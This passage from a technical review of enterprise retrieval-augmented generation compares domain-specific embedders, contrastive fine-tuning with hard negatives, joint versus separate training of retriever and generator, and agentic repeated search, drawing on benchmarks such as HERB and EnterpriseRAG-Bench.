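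With the general embedders, about three quarters of the answers were correct, although the search found the labelled passage only about half the time. Another passage may have contained the answer, or the generator may have learned it during training. This would explain why a 34-point gap in retrieval shrank to about 18 points in correctness.

The researchers have a stake in the result because they founded Isaacus, which makes Kanon 2 Embedder and sponsored the benchmark. They disclose this and have released the data and code, so others can rerun the test. They worded the questions to share as few words as possible with the passages, which puts keyword search at a disadvantage. They report no results for BM25, hybrid search or a reranker, though a reranker might have narrowed the gap by moving up passages that the general embedders ranked too low. GPT-5.2 graded all the answers, including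 its own, but an internal check put its grading accuracy at 99%, and its own answers scored slightly below Gemini's.

A difference of 34 questions in 100 is too large to be due to chance. The benchmark is good evidence that the choice of embedder can matter far more than the choice between two strong generators. It is weaker evidence that this product would perform best on a firm's leases or employment contracts.

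Other specialist models also score best in their developers' own tests. *Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine* (2025) introduced a medical model, MedTE, that beat existing embedders on a benchmark its developers had assembled. *CardioEmbed* (2025) then tested MedTE on cardiology texts, where the model ranked the right passage first for 83.7% of questions, behind another medical model, MedEmbed (91.6%), and the general-purpose GTE-Base (92.3%). Medical models may be too broad for cardiology. The cardiology model that *CardioEmbed* introduced scored highest, at 99.6%, up from 93.8% for the general model it was based on.

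A vendor's training data can also overlap with a public test. *TeleEmbedBench* (2026) compares a telecommunications embedder with the general model it was built on. The telecommunications model was 17% more accurate on 512-token passages and 6% more accurate on 2,048-token passages. Its developers have not disclosed which documents they trained it on, so outsiders can't tell whether the test documents were among them. A buyer who tests on private files avoids this problem, because the vendor can't have trained on them.

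Exposure to a field's text does not make a model good at searching it. In *Retrieving Semantically Similar Decisions under Noisy Institutional Labels* (2025), a general-purpose OpenAI embedder beat a model trained from scratch on about 30,000 court decisions. The legal model had learned to fill in missing words but had not had contrastive training, which teaches a model to place related decisions close together.

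### How contrastive fine-tuning works

Contrastive fine-tuning trains an embedding model on questions, each paired with a passage that answers it (the positive) and one or more passages that don't (the negatives). It adjusts the model so that the question's vector moves closer to the positive's vector and away from the negatives' vectors.

Some organisations already have suitable questions. At the Romanian agency, Mușetoiu paired the user's original description of a problem with the subject and resolution of the same ticket, which gave 4,835 pairs. Where no such questions exist, a language model can write them. In *Accurate RAG*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2025) prompt a model to write simple and complex questions from each passage, and the software discards any that the model can't then answer from that passage. In *Democratizing Cross-Project Knowledge for Transforming Water Governance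 and Climate Resilience*, Alàs, Palacín and colleagues (2026) are stricter and also require the model to quote the exact words that support the answer. Their documents yielded 1,064 usable examples about water and 846 about climate.

Synthetic questions are easy to generate, but a model that writes a question from a passage tends to reuse the passage's words. An employee who has never read the policy asks about "unused holiday" when the policy calls it "annual leave entitlement". Training on synthetic questions therefore gives the embedder few examples of matching different terms for the same thing.

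The simplest negatives are the other passages in the same training batch. If a batch holds 16 questions with their positives, each question has 15 negatives. Most of these are too easy, because any embedder can already tell a carry-over rule from a parking policy. Hard negatives are passages that look relevant but aren't. Nguyen and colleagues mine them by running each question through the untuned embedder, removing the known positive from the top results and picking one of the rest at random. People can also read the results and label each one relevant or irrelevant, which is slower but catches mistakes.

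For a question *q*, a positive passage *p*⁺ and a negative passage *p*⁻, the loss that training tries to reduce is

*L* = −log [ exp(*S*(*q*, *p*⁺)/τ) / ( exp(*S*(*q*, *p*⁺)/τ) + exp(*S*(*q*, *p*⁻)/τ) ) ].

*S* is the similarity score, such as cosine similarity. The loss depends only on the differences between scores, and the temperature τ sets how strongly those differences count. Each additional negative adds a term to the denominator. Suppose the current leave policy scores 0.60 for the part-time employee's question, the 2021 handbook scores 0.70, and τ is 0.1. The fraction is then about 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. If training moves the scores to 0.75 for the policy and 0.55 for the handbook, the fraction rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

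The loss depends on accurate labels. Suppose a staff FAQ also states the current carry-over limit, but the training data lists only the policy as a positive. The FAQ ranks near the top for the question, so the mining step picks it as a hard negative, and training pushes it away from a question it answers. *ARHN* (2026) describes how such false negatives give the model contradictory signals and make the results and the training less stable. *MoganColBERT-TR* (2026) points to another source of false negatives. When software splits documents into passages, a second passage from the same document as the positive often ranks near the top and ends up as a negative.

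*Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) takes the common precaution of accepting a mined negative only if its similarity to the question is below 95% of the positive's. If the positive scores 0.80, the limit is 0.76, so a candidate at 0.78 is excluded because it may be relevant. *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025) combines this rule with negatives from BM25 and random sampling, so that the model trains on negatives of varying difficulty.

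The 95% rule can remove useful negatives when a company's documents resemble one another. Another country's leave policy may score almost the same as the right one, so the rule would exclude it from the negatives, even though the retriever needs to be trained to reject it. *CA-HNM* (2026) proposes choosing negatives by structured facts as well as similarity, so that a passage qualifies because its scope or target conflicts with the question's. A firm that has already labelled its passages by jurisdiction and version could use those labels for this.

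After training, the software normally has to recompute every passage's vector, since the old vectors came from a different model. Mușetoiu kept the new vectors in a parallel table, which allowed a comparison of the old and new retrievers on the same questions before switching.

### Gains on one kind of document, losses on another

The Romanian project shows why fine-tuning is appealing and one way it can fail unnoticed. Its corpus had about 24,000 passages from support tickets and 815 from procedures, manuals and other documents. Mușetoiu first fine-tuned BGE-M3 on the tickets alone.

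| Retriever | Tickets: recall@10 | Tickets: MRR | Documents: recall@10 | Documents: MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.663 | 0.489 | 0.881 | 0.613 |
| Tuned on tickets | 0.850 | 0.684 | 0.849 | 0.562 |
| Tuned on tickets and documents | 0.850 | 0.677 | 0.881 | 0.632 |

Tuning greatly improved search over the tickets but made search over the documents worse than with the untuned model. Neither the training curves nor the ticket test showed this drop, and Mușetoiu found it only after building a separate test for documents. A language model running on the agency's own hardware then wrote questions for every document passage, and a second round of training on both the ticket and document data recovered the lost performance.

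The drop in recall@10 on documents amounts to only four of the 126 test questions. But recall at 1, 5 and 20 also fell, so the damage was probably real. The document questions were synthetic and written in the same way as those used for the repair, which gives the repaired model an advantage.

Tuning doesn't always have this side effect. *Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026) reports that fine-tuning embedders to resist distracting passages barely changed their scores on other benchmarks. In *FinBERT2* (2025), a retriever trained for finance stayed competitive with general models on general text. But tuning can also do much more harm. In *TriageRAG* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026), tuning a retriever on the questions it had failed cut recall@5 on medical text from 0.48 to 0.34.

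Before training anything, Mușetoiu had raised the system's score on an internal test from 62% to 81% by adopting hybrid search and routing each type of question to suitable documents. The tuned retriever's effect on answers was harder to see. With it, the system passed 20 of 27 automatic checks, and it passed four more of the checks on generated text than before. Mușetoiu later found that the server had been silently cutting off the start of long prompts, including the top-ranked passages, which would limit the benefit of ranking the best passage first.

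Nguyen and colleagues did measure answers, on 150 questions about company financial reports. With a generator of 9 billion parameters, tuning the embedder on synthetic questions raised the number of correct answers from 58 (38.7%) to 63 (42.0%). Their method of converting the PDFs to text made more difference. With the untuned embedder, it led to 58 correct answers, compared with 52 and 40 for two settings of a standard conversion tool.

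Many projects never test the generated answers. Alàs and colleagues report that MRR rose by 26.7% relative to a baseline system, and they credit both the two tuned embedders and a search that follows each document's structure. They leave evaluating answer quality to future work.

### Better rankings without better answers

Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, tested the whole retrieval-augmented generation pipeline. They used AGORA, a curated archive of 947 laws, standards and other documents on AI policy, which policy researchers had already divided into 7,893 passages. Their retriever was ColBERTv2, which keeps a vector for every token instead of one for the whole passage. To score a passage, it finds the most similar passage token for each question token and adds up those similarities.

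A language model wrote questions about policy trends, comparisons and individual documents. The untuned retriever fetched 20 passages for each question, and people marked every passage as relevant or irrelevant. The researchers paired each relevant passage with each irrelevant one, which turned 127 questions into 8,339 training examples. They trained one version of the retriever with these irrelevant passages as negatives, one with automatically mined negatives and one with a mixture, then tested all three on 50 other labelled questions.

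| Retriever | MRR | Recall@5 | Recall@10 | Recall@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.642 | 0.220 | 0.347 | 0.585 |
| Mined negatives | 0.748 | 0.289 | 0.384 | 0.484 |
| Labelled negatives | 0.727 | 0.268 | 0.398 | 0.506 |
| Mixed negatives | 0.726 | 0.301 | 0.401 | 0.484 |

All three tuned versions were better near the top of the list and worse at 20. To see how that can happen, suppose four passages in the corpus are relevant to a question.

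| | Ranks of the four relevant passages | Reciprocal rank | Recall@5 | Recall@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 2, 9, 14, 18 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 4/4 |
| After tuning | 1, 4, 27, 33 | 1 | 2/4 | 2/4 |

Tuning the retriever moves the first relevant passage from second place to first, which doubles the reciprocal rank, but two other relevant passages drop out of the top 20. The tuned retriever is therefore worse for a question that compares four countries' laws, though better for one that a single passage can answer.

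The system in the study gave the generator the top 20 passages, so recall@20 mattered most, and that was the figure that fell after training. The same training might have helped a system that passes on only five passages.

Mathur and colleagues then scored the answers to 300 questions based on expert commentary. They also tuned the generator, Mistral-7B-Instruct, by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes answers people preferred more likely relative to those they rejected. Mistral wrote one detailed and one brief answer to each of 2,000 questions, and annotators picked the better one.

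| Retriever | Generator | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mistral | 0.581 |
| Untuned | Mistral | 0.605 |
| Tuned | Mistral | 0.580 |
| Untuned | Tuned Mistral | 0.601 |
| Tuned | Tuned Mistral | 0.559 |
| None | GPT-5.4 | 0.777 |

Untuned Mistral did no better with the tuned retriever than with no documents. The setup with both parts tuned did worst of the six. But these differences are small for 300 questions, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so a drop from 0.605 to 0.580 could easily be chance. The safe conclusion is that tuning didn't help and may or may not have done harm.

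The tuned generator may have added so little because its training gave it no practice at picking out the right passage from 20 mixed ones. Mistral was given the source document when it wrote both answers. The tuned generator's groundedness rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.80, but the judge was untuned Mistral. A policy expert who reviewed some of the system's answers found one that first claimed Turkey's AI strategy sorts systems into tiers of risk, then said the strategy doesn't mention such tiers.

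### Confident errors about missing documents

Some of the 300 questions concerned documents that weren't in the archive. One was about which section of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 provides for AI research institutes. The archive had only earlier years' acts, so the retriever returned those, and the untuned generator sometimes presented their contents as those of the 2026 act. The tuned generator avoided this mistake, which counts in favour of the preference training.

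Another question was about the role South Korea expected its public sector to play in adopting AI. The archive had nothing on the subject, so the search returned documents from the United States, Singapore, China and Australia, and the generator described their policies as South Korea's. In some similar cases, the generator instead responded that it had no relevant context and named the countries the passages came from.

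A good retriever can make this kind of error more likely. When the right document is missing, a weak retriever may return text so clearly off-topic that the generator ignores it, while a strong one finds last year's version of the same act, which can mislead it. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) found that irrelevant passages from stronger retrievers misled generators more than those from weaker ones, and that irrelevant passages were more likely to mislead when ranked higher. Mathur and colleagues give examples of such errors but don't count them, so we can't tell how much these errors contributed to the overall scores.

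The tuned retriever was also prone to confusing jurisdictions. For a question about Virginia, the version trained on mined negatives ranked a West Virginia bill sixth. For a question about organisations "other than" major governmental bodies, the version trained on labelled negatives returned a US executive order in the first three places. A filter on the issuing authority would prevent the first error far more reliably than more training, but it would need extra logic to prevent the second.

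### Why one specialised retriever helped and the other didn't

One obvious difference between these projects is their training data. Isaacus sells an embedder for legal text in general, while Mathur and colleagues had only 127 labelled questions. Their set contained 8,339 examples, but most of these repeated the same questions with different pairs of passages, so it was less varied than its size suggests. The Romanian project had 4,835 separate questions from real users and got a large gain in retrieval.

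The kind of question used for training and testing matters as much as the number. The AI-policy study used synthetic questions to train the retriever and measure its MRR, but scored answers on 300 questions drawn from factual statements in published commentary. The tuned retriever may have improved on the synthetic questions but not on the others. The legal benchmark used the same 100 questions to test both the search and the answers.

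The choice of negatives probably isn't the main explanation, because all three tuned versions in the AI-policy study had higher MRR and lower recall@20, even though one used only negatives that people had checked. Part of the pattern may come from how the researchers labelled the test questions. They looked for relevant passages only among the untuned retriever's top 50 results. If a tuned version found a relevant passage outside those 50, it got no credit for it, and that passage took a place from one that would have counted. This favours the untuned retriever, as the researchers acknowledge, so the rise in MRR is more convincing and the fall in recall@20 less so.

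Butler and Butler's test also differed from the AI-policy study in that the corpus always contained the right passage, because they wrote every question from a passage in it. Such a test will overstate the benefit of a better retriever to a firm whose staff often ask about things nobody has written down.

The generator, Mistral 7B, is small and far weaker than the models on sale in December 2026. A stronger one might have ignored last year's act or made better use of 20 passages. GPT-5.4's score of 0.777 doesn't show whether it would, because the researchers never gave GPT-5.4 the retrieved passages. The legal benchmark doesn't show this either, because both of its generators were strong.

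No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. The simplest explanation seems to be how much retrieval improved. The legal embedder retrieved the needed passage for 34 more questions in every hundred, whereas the tuned ColBERT retrieved fewer of the labelled passages at the depth the generator used. *RARE* (2026), which tests search over collections of very similar documents, is consistent with this. Across all its subject areas, answers were far more accurate when the top ten results contained all the evidence.

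A firm can therefore learn more from a few hundred of its own users' questions than from either benchmark. For each question, someone should pool the results of all the candidate retrievers, so that none has an advantage, and mark every passage that answers the question. The candidates should include hybrid search with a general embedder. The firm should measure recall at the number of passages that the generator will receive, separately for each type of document. It should then test the finished answers that the system produces with the best retriever, including its answers to some questions that the corpus can't answer.

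### Tuning the retriever and generator separately or together

A firm that decides to train both components has to choose how. Training each one separately requires labels that connect questions to the right passages. Joint training needs only questions and answers, because the generator's success shows which passages were useful. One method, RAG-Sequence, calculates the probability of an answer *a* to a question *q* as

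*P*(*a* | *q*) = Σ *P*(*d* | *q*) × *P*(*a* | *q*, *d*),

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages *d*. The retriever supplies the first factor and the generator the second. Suppose the retriever gives two passages equal weight, and the generator produces the right answer with probability 0.8 from one and 0.1 from the other. The total is 0.45. Moving the weights to 0.9 and 0.1 raises it to 0.73, so training pushes the retriever towards the useful passage without anyone having labelled it. A variant called RAG-Token applies the sum to each token of the answer in turn.

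At the bank Capital One, Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025) compared the approaches in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They combined two small embedding models with two generators, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and retrieved five passages from Wikipedia for each question. They also tried a two-phase method that uses the joint objective but trains the generator first and the retriever afterwards. The table gives averages over the four combinations on two public question sets. "Exact match" is the percentage of answers identical to the reference.

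| What they trained | HotPotQA: exact match | HotPotQA: recall@5 | PopQA: exact match | PopQA: recall@5 | Hours on HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.3 | 19.1 | 12.6 | 17.4 | 0 |
| Retriever only | 11.1 | 21.4 | 18.2 | 30.8 | 3.5 |
| Generator only | 28.4 | 19.1 | 32.1 | 17.4 | 23.8 |
| Both, separately | 29.3 | 21.4 | 40.6 | 30.8 | 27.4 |
| Both, in two phases | 30.0 | 25.1 | 41.0 | 33.3 | 61.0 |
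| Both, jointly (RAG-Token) | 29.5 | 24.3 | 41.6 | 33.1 | 49.3 |

The three ways of training both parts gave nearly equal answer scores, and separate training took about half as long as joint training. Lawton and colleagues recommend separate training wherever labelled passages exist. Without labels, they recommend joint training if good learning rates (the size of each training step) are already known, and two-phase training if the firm still has to search for them. It is unclear how long two-phase training takes. The paper's summary gives 61 hours, but its figures for the four individual combinations average about 37, which would make two-phase training faster than joint training.

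The table seems to suggest that a firm should train the generator before the retriever, though part of the generator's gain probably came from learning to give the short answers that an exact-match score requires, which a company's users may not want. On PopQA, the tuned retriever added 5.6 points with the original generator and 8.5 with the tuned one, so the two kinds of training reinforced each other. On HotPotQA, it added less than a point with either generator. The searches were also poor by commercial standards, finding at most a third of the relevant passages, and the pipelines had no reranker.

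Joint training also brings engineering problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three: the software has to refresh the index as the retriever changes, only the few retrieved passages provide a training signal, and training is unstable unless the retriever starts from a good pre-trained model. Lawton and colleagues trained the embedder on labelled passages without re-indexing by keeping the passage vectors fixed and changing only how the model embeds questions.

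Joint training can also make the parts harder to replace. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem* (2026) trained a reranker and a generator together and got better results than from training them separately. But the generator came to depend less on the fine order of the passages, so improving the reranker alone brought less visible benefit. This matters to a firm that chose RAG so it could switch to a better language model later. A retriever trained on labelled passages doesn't depend on any particular generator, so the firm can keep it when it switches.

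## Deciding whether to search once or repeatedly

Most of the systems described so far follow a fixed sequence and search only once. In an agentic system, the language model controls the search instead. In a common design called ReAct, the model writes down what information is still missing, calls a tool such as a search, reads the result, and then either repeats these steps or answers.

Repeated search can reach documents that no single query would find, but it costs more, takes longer and can carry an early mistake into every later search. In published tests, it has helped most when the agent also had a good way to get from one document to the next.

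### A question that takes three searches

At the hypothetical company, a part-time employee asks, "I cancelled a week off in March to fix the payroll outage. How many extra days can I carry over, and who approves them?" The answer depends on three documents:

- A support ticket about the outage gives the repair work the name "Lantern".
- In a chat thread, the head of personnel writes, "Everyone on Lantern can claim under 7.4."
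- Section 7.4 of the leave policy, headed "Operational recall", allows three additional days with the finance director's approval.

A single search finds the ordinary carry-over rule and the ticket, which mentions the payroll outage. The chat message shares none of the question's important words, and section 7.4 uses different terms, so both rank too low. The generator then answers "five days, with your head of department's approval", which is the rule for ordinary leave. Passing more passages might bring in section 7.4, but without the chat message the generator would have no evidence that the section applies.

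An agent can read the ticket, search for "Lantern leave", read the chat message and then search for section 7.4. Each new query uses a term that the agent learned from the previous result. Related company records often have no explicit links between them. *WinSyn* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer's email about a bug that leads to a chat message and then to a ticket, though nothing in the data links the three.

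### Deep search in a simulated software company

In *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025) present HERB, a test for such questions that they built at the software company Salesforce. They first wrote 41 question templates, then used a language model to simulate the work that would produce the evidence. One template asks for the employee IDs of everyone who wrote or reviewed a product's requirements document. To answer it, a system must find the document's author, find the people who gave feedback in chats and meetings, and look up all their IDs.

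The simulated company has 530 employees and 30 products. Its 39,190 records include 33,632 chat messages, 3,562 pull requests (proposed code changes), 400 documents and 321 meeting transcripts. Of the 815 answerable questions, 238 are about content such as product feedback, 260 ask for people, 187 for links and 130 for customers. Another 699 questions have no answer in the records. GPT-4o rated the content answers from 1 to 100, and the other answers were scored on how well their names or links matched the correct ones.

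The best of six methods that retrieve once, a hybrid search with GPT-4o as the generator, averaged 20.6 over the four types of question. A ReAct agent, also using GPT-4o, averaged 33.0. The improvement may not come from repeated search alone, because the agent also had eight lookup tools, such as one that turns a customer ID into a company name. The agent scored 41.4 on customer questions, where the hybrid search scored zero, but it did slightly worse on content questions, at 32.2 against 34.9.

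The agent also rarely repeated its search. Choubey and colleagues list the tools it used on 50 questions, and it searched the text more than once on only six. The higher average is therefore better evidence for lookup tools than for repeated searching.

The researchers made the search progressively easier to test whether search or reasoning limited the systems' performance. The table gives average scores for three of the eight models they tested.

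| What the model had to work with | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent searching all records | 33.0 | 25.4 | 19.0 |
| Agent searching only the right product's records | 43.4 | 41.9 | 34.8 |
| All of that product's records, with no search | 38.8 | 76.6 | 58.7 |
| Only the evidence needed | 61.7 | 85.8 | 76.9 |

Gemini's main problem was search. Giving it all the product's records instead of making it search them added 35 points, and removing the irrelevant records added only nine more. GPT-4o had trouble both finding the evidence and using it, since it scored only 62 even when given exactly the right evidence.

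Some errors would have remained even with perfect retrieval. The researchers examined 50 questions on which Gemini scored zero despite having the evidence, and found flawed reasoning in 32 and neglected evidence in 16. For example, when a question asked which customer had the most active bugs, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 tended to count reopened bugs but not those that nobody had fixed.

### What newer agents gain

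In *Follow the Entities*, Jeong, Jauhar and colleagues (2026) had newer models answer HERB's 238 content questions by searching 6,365 documents with ordinary shell commands. GPT-5.5 scored 62.3, close to the 66.9 it scored when given only the right documents, so search was no longer its main problem on these questions. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, scored 44.9 when it searched and 72.9 when given the right documents.

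These scores aren't comparable with the 2025 averages, because the test left out three of the four question types and used a smaller collection and a different grader. The upper limits are also uncertain, because the cheaper model oddly did better when given the right documents. Searching clearly used more input tokens, though. GPT-5.5 processed about 598,000 per question when it searched and 11,400 when it received the right documents directly.

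On a much larger collection, an agent often did worse than a single keyword search. For *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026), the search company Onyx and a researcher at UC Berkeley generated about 500,000 documents for a fictional company and wrote 500 questions. Two single-search methods each returned ten documents, while the agent could explore the files for up to ten minutes. GPT-5.4 wrote all the answers.

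| Measure | BM25, once | Embeddings, once | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all questions | 68.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| Required facts included, all questions | 56.0% | 42.9% | 61.1% |
| Correct: simple questions about one document | 79.4% | 50.3% | 65.7% |
| Correct: questions about one project's documents | 60.0% | 52.5% | 37.5% |
| Relevant documents found: questions needing every relevant document | 46.5% | 33.4% | 59.0% |

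The agent was better at collecting scattered evidence, because after finding one relevant document it could look through the files nearby. But on the 20 questions that needed every relevant document, it gave fewer correct answers than BM25 (35% against 40%). Its tools may explain some of its losses. It searched for exact text with no ranking, so the two systems differed in their search tools as well as in how many times they searched. Sun and colleagues didn't test an agent that could call BM25.

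Jeong and colleagues improved the agent by giving it a page for each person, project and product that recurs across documents. Software finds these entities and creates the pages before anyone asks a question. Each page lists the entity's alternative names, key facts and every document that mentions it. A page for "Lantern" would link the ticket to the chat thread, so the agent would not have to guess the right query.

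GPT-5.5 scored 76.6 with the map and 65.6 without it on multi-document questions from Onyx's benchmark, using a reduced collection of 2,819 documents. A single BM25 search scored 63.7 and a single embedding search 65.1, so repeated search without the map was barely better than searching once. Averaged over three benchmarks, the map also cut the agents' input tokens by 34 to 57%, depending on the model. Building the map for the reduced collection cost about $75 with the cheapest model and up to $4,700 with the most expensive, and a map built by the cheapest model still helped the others. A firm would need separate maps for different access levels, because a page that combines facts from several documents can reveal some that the user isn't allowed to see.

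### ADORE and the decision to stop

An agent also needs a rule for when to stop searching. *Orchestrating Specialized Agents for Trustworthy Enterprise RAG* (You, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ADORE, a system they built at Atlassian, a workplace software company, to write long reports. A central agent, the orchestrator, sends simple factual questions to a fast search and complex ones to a group of specialised agents. One asks the user to clarify the request, and another drafts a plan that the user can edit. A third runs the searches, a fourth handles the web, and a fifth writes the outline and the report.

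The agents keep their findings in a store called the Memory Bank, which links each claim to the sources and excerpts that support it. The store also records which section of the report each piece of evidence belongs to, and the writing agent may use only the evidence for the section it is working on. After each round of searching, the system checks whether every planned section has enough support. It searches again for any that don't and stops once they all do, rather than after a fixed number of rounds.

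The check depends on the plan and what counts as support. In the leave example, the plan would have two parts, the number of days and the approver. The ordinary carry-over rule seems to answer both, so the system might stop after one search with the wrong answer. This kind of check is better at detecting missing evidence than evidence that applies to a different case.

ADORE scored 52.65 on DeepResearch Bench, a public set of 100 research tasks, placing it first on the leaderboard, just ahead of two systems that scored 52.44 and 52.43. On DeepConsult, a set of business research tasks, an LLM judge preferred ADORE's reports to those of ChatGPT Deep Research in 77% of comparisons and preferred ChatGPT's in 4%. ADORE scored 64.1 on Atlassian's own benchmark, where 50 represents a report written by a person.

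The paper by You and colleagues comes entirely from Atlassian employees, and outsiders can't check its internal benchmark. The two public benchmarks test the quality of long reports, not whether a system can find a rule in a company's files. The paper also gives no costs and includes no test of the system without the Memory Bank or the stopping rule, so the scores don't show how much either contributed. It leaves measuring citation accuracy to future work, even though traceable claims are the main purpose of the design.

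### Retrievers trained on single questions

Developers usually train a retriever on complete questions. An agent may instead search for a few keywords, such as "Lantern leave", that make sense only given its earlier steps. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) found that this mismatch severely limited neural retrievers. Rewriting the agent's queries as natural-language questions helped these retrievers, but only when the rewriting used more than the query itself. The same rewriting made BM25 worse.

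Another solution is to train the retriever on an agent's searches. *Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent one candidate passage at a time and lets it continue to a final answer. A passage becomes a positive training example only if it is relevant to the current query and the final answer is correct. The gains can be modest. *ITER* (2026) built its training examples around the agent's position in the search, which raised task success from 43.7% to 45.3% on one benchmark and left it unchanged at 72.0% on another.

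A second mismatch comes from the system's own mistakes. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a retriever that searches in steps without calling a language model. At each step, the embedding model encodes the question together with all the passages found so far, and the retriever adds the closest new passage. The model is normally trained only on histories of correct passages, but in use, any wrong passage it retrieves stays in the history and influences every later search.

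On questions that needed four passages, 70% of the retrieval histories at the third step already contained a wrong passage. Across all questions, the retriever found a missing passage next 67% of the time when the history had no wrong passages and 28% of the time when it had any. Part of that gap exists because harder questions produce more mistakes. To isolate the effect of the wrong passages, the researchers deleted them from a fixed set of histories, and the success rate rose from 20.8% to 32.1%.

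Their remedy, on-policy training, uses the histories that the model itself produces:

1. At the start of each pass through the training data, the current model searches for evidence on the training questions.
2. Half of the training examples come from the histories this produces, including those with mistakes. The other half contain only correct passages.
3. For each history, the target is the earliest needed passage that is still missing. The other missing passages don't count as negatives, because finding them would also be progress.
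4. Contrastive fine-tuning then moves the vector for the question and its history towards the target.

The firm can keep its existing passage vectors with the new model. On MuSiQue, a public set of multi-step questions, the new model raised the share of questions with all the evidence in the top five passages from 44.6% to 50.5%. It did only slightly better than the old model when there were no earlier mistakes (69% against 67%), but after two or more mistakes it found a missing passage about twice as often (29% against 15%). The same generator answered 44.1% of questions correctly with the new model's passages, up from 38.6% with the old model's.

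The method needs training questions that list every required passage in order, which few firms have. Its tests used Wikipedia-style text and included no queries written by an agent. An agent can also discard a misleading passage, whereas this retriever keeps every passage it has found in its query. Still, a company agent could make the same kind of mistake if it found a marketing campaign also named "Lantern" and searched for that campaign's leave rules.

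### When repeated search is worth the cost

*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin et al., 2026) compared an agent with a fixed pipeline that rewrites the question, searches once and reranks. With GPT and Qwen models, the agent needed on average 3.3 times as many input tokens, 1.9 times as many output tokens and 1.5 times as much time. It was better at rewriting queries, but it searched again for only about 10% of questions, and about half of the documents it then retrieved were the same as before. The fixed pipeline's reranker improved the results more than searching again did. Most questions in the public datasets tested had only one or two relevant documents, so the agent had little reason to search again.

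The gains can be larger when a question and its evidence have little wording in common. *AgenticRAG* (2026) tested an agent on BRIGHT, a benchmark of such questions. The agent ranked a relevant document first 5.9 times as often as a single search did, and used 2.6 times as many tokens. Its lead over the best embedding model was smaller, with a recall@1 of 49.6% compared with about 28%.

Repeated searching doesn't guarantee a complete answer. Sutradhar and colleagues tested two agents using GPT-5.4 on simulated projects with fewer than 200 emails each. On long answers such as project status reports, a ReAct agent scored 0.50 out of 1 for completeness, while an agent that planned sub-questions and could search for up to ten rounds scored 0.43. Extra attempts also bring diminishing returns. On HERB, the GPT-4o agent's average score rose from 33.0 with one attempt per question to 36.7 with five,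 but only to 37.3 with twenty.

A single search is therefore the sensible default for questions that one document can answer, such as the ordinary carry-over limit. Repeated search is worth trying when one document supplies the name or number needed to find the next, when the answer combines records about people or customers, or when the user needs a list drawn from many sources and can wait for it. If users will act on such a list, someone should check it for omissions.

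A system can also fail by choosing the wrong method for a question. In Ferrazzi and colleagues' test on factual claims, an agent that could choose whether to search did so for only 49% of the claims that required it. A safer design always runs one good search, then lets the agent continue. To test whether continuing is worthwhile, a firm can give the agent the same hybrid search and reranker as the fixed pipeline, then compare the two on correct answers, tokens and waiting time for each type of question.

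## Choosing or training the generator

The generator turns the retrieved passages into an answer. A firm can rent a strong general model from a vendor, or it can train a smaller open model on examples from its own field and run it on its own machines. Training can make up much of the difference in quality between the two, but some common training methods leave the smaller model relying too heavily on whatever the search returns.

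### Why firms train smaller models

Privacy often decides the choice of generator. Many financial institutions can't send compliance questions to a hosted model because both the questions and the documents are confidential, according to Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026) in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Running a model on their own hardware limits them, in practice, to models with about 12 billion parameters. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) report in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* that many nuclear utilities also aren't allowed to send plant documents to outside servers, and that regulators want to inspect a model's weights, training data and search index in one place. Closed models meet neither requirement, however accurate they are.

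Firms also want control over style. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) suggests fine-tuning a model on internal texts to adapt it to legal terminology, medical reports or technical jargon. Fine-tuning changes how a model writes. When BMW fine-tuned GPT-4o on questions about its car manuals, the average answer shrank from 166 tokens to 26.

Cost is a weaker reason to choose a small or self-hosted model than it looks. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026), which argues for small medical models, puts the yearly cost of 10,000 diagnostic cases at $72 for its own system, $110 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $128 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even the larger saving, $56 a year, wouldn't pay for an afternoon of an engineer's time. The cost of self-hosting also depends on how busy the machines are. In BMW's estimates, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters cost $0.38 per million input tokens at full load and $6.45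 with six users at a time, while GPT-4o cost $2.75 at any load.

### Retrieval or training

The BMW figures come from Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026). *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* compares an unmodified model and a fine-tuned one, each with and without retrieved passages. The documents were car manuals and internal tickets about quality defects. GPT-4o wrote the questions and graded the answers.

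Retrieval consistently beat fine-tuning. It also let the open Llama models catch up with GPT-4o on the manuals, although GPT-4o was clearly better when no model had retrieved passages. Once the larger Llama had passages, fine-tuning it made no detectable difference.

To weigh accuracy against cost, Sturm and colleagues calculated the expected cost of obtaining one correct answer:

*C* = [*G* + *V* + *H*(1 − *R*)(1 − *S*)] / [1 − *R*(1 − *S*)].

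*G* is the cost of running the system once, *V* the cost of a person checking the answer, and *H* the cost of a person finding the answer without the system. *S* is the share of answers that are correct, and *R* is the chance that a user tries again after a wrong one. Assuming *V* is $0.10 and *H* is $1, a correct answer costs about $0.23 when *G* is $0.01, *S* is 0.8 and *R* is 0.5.

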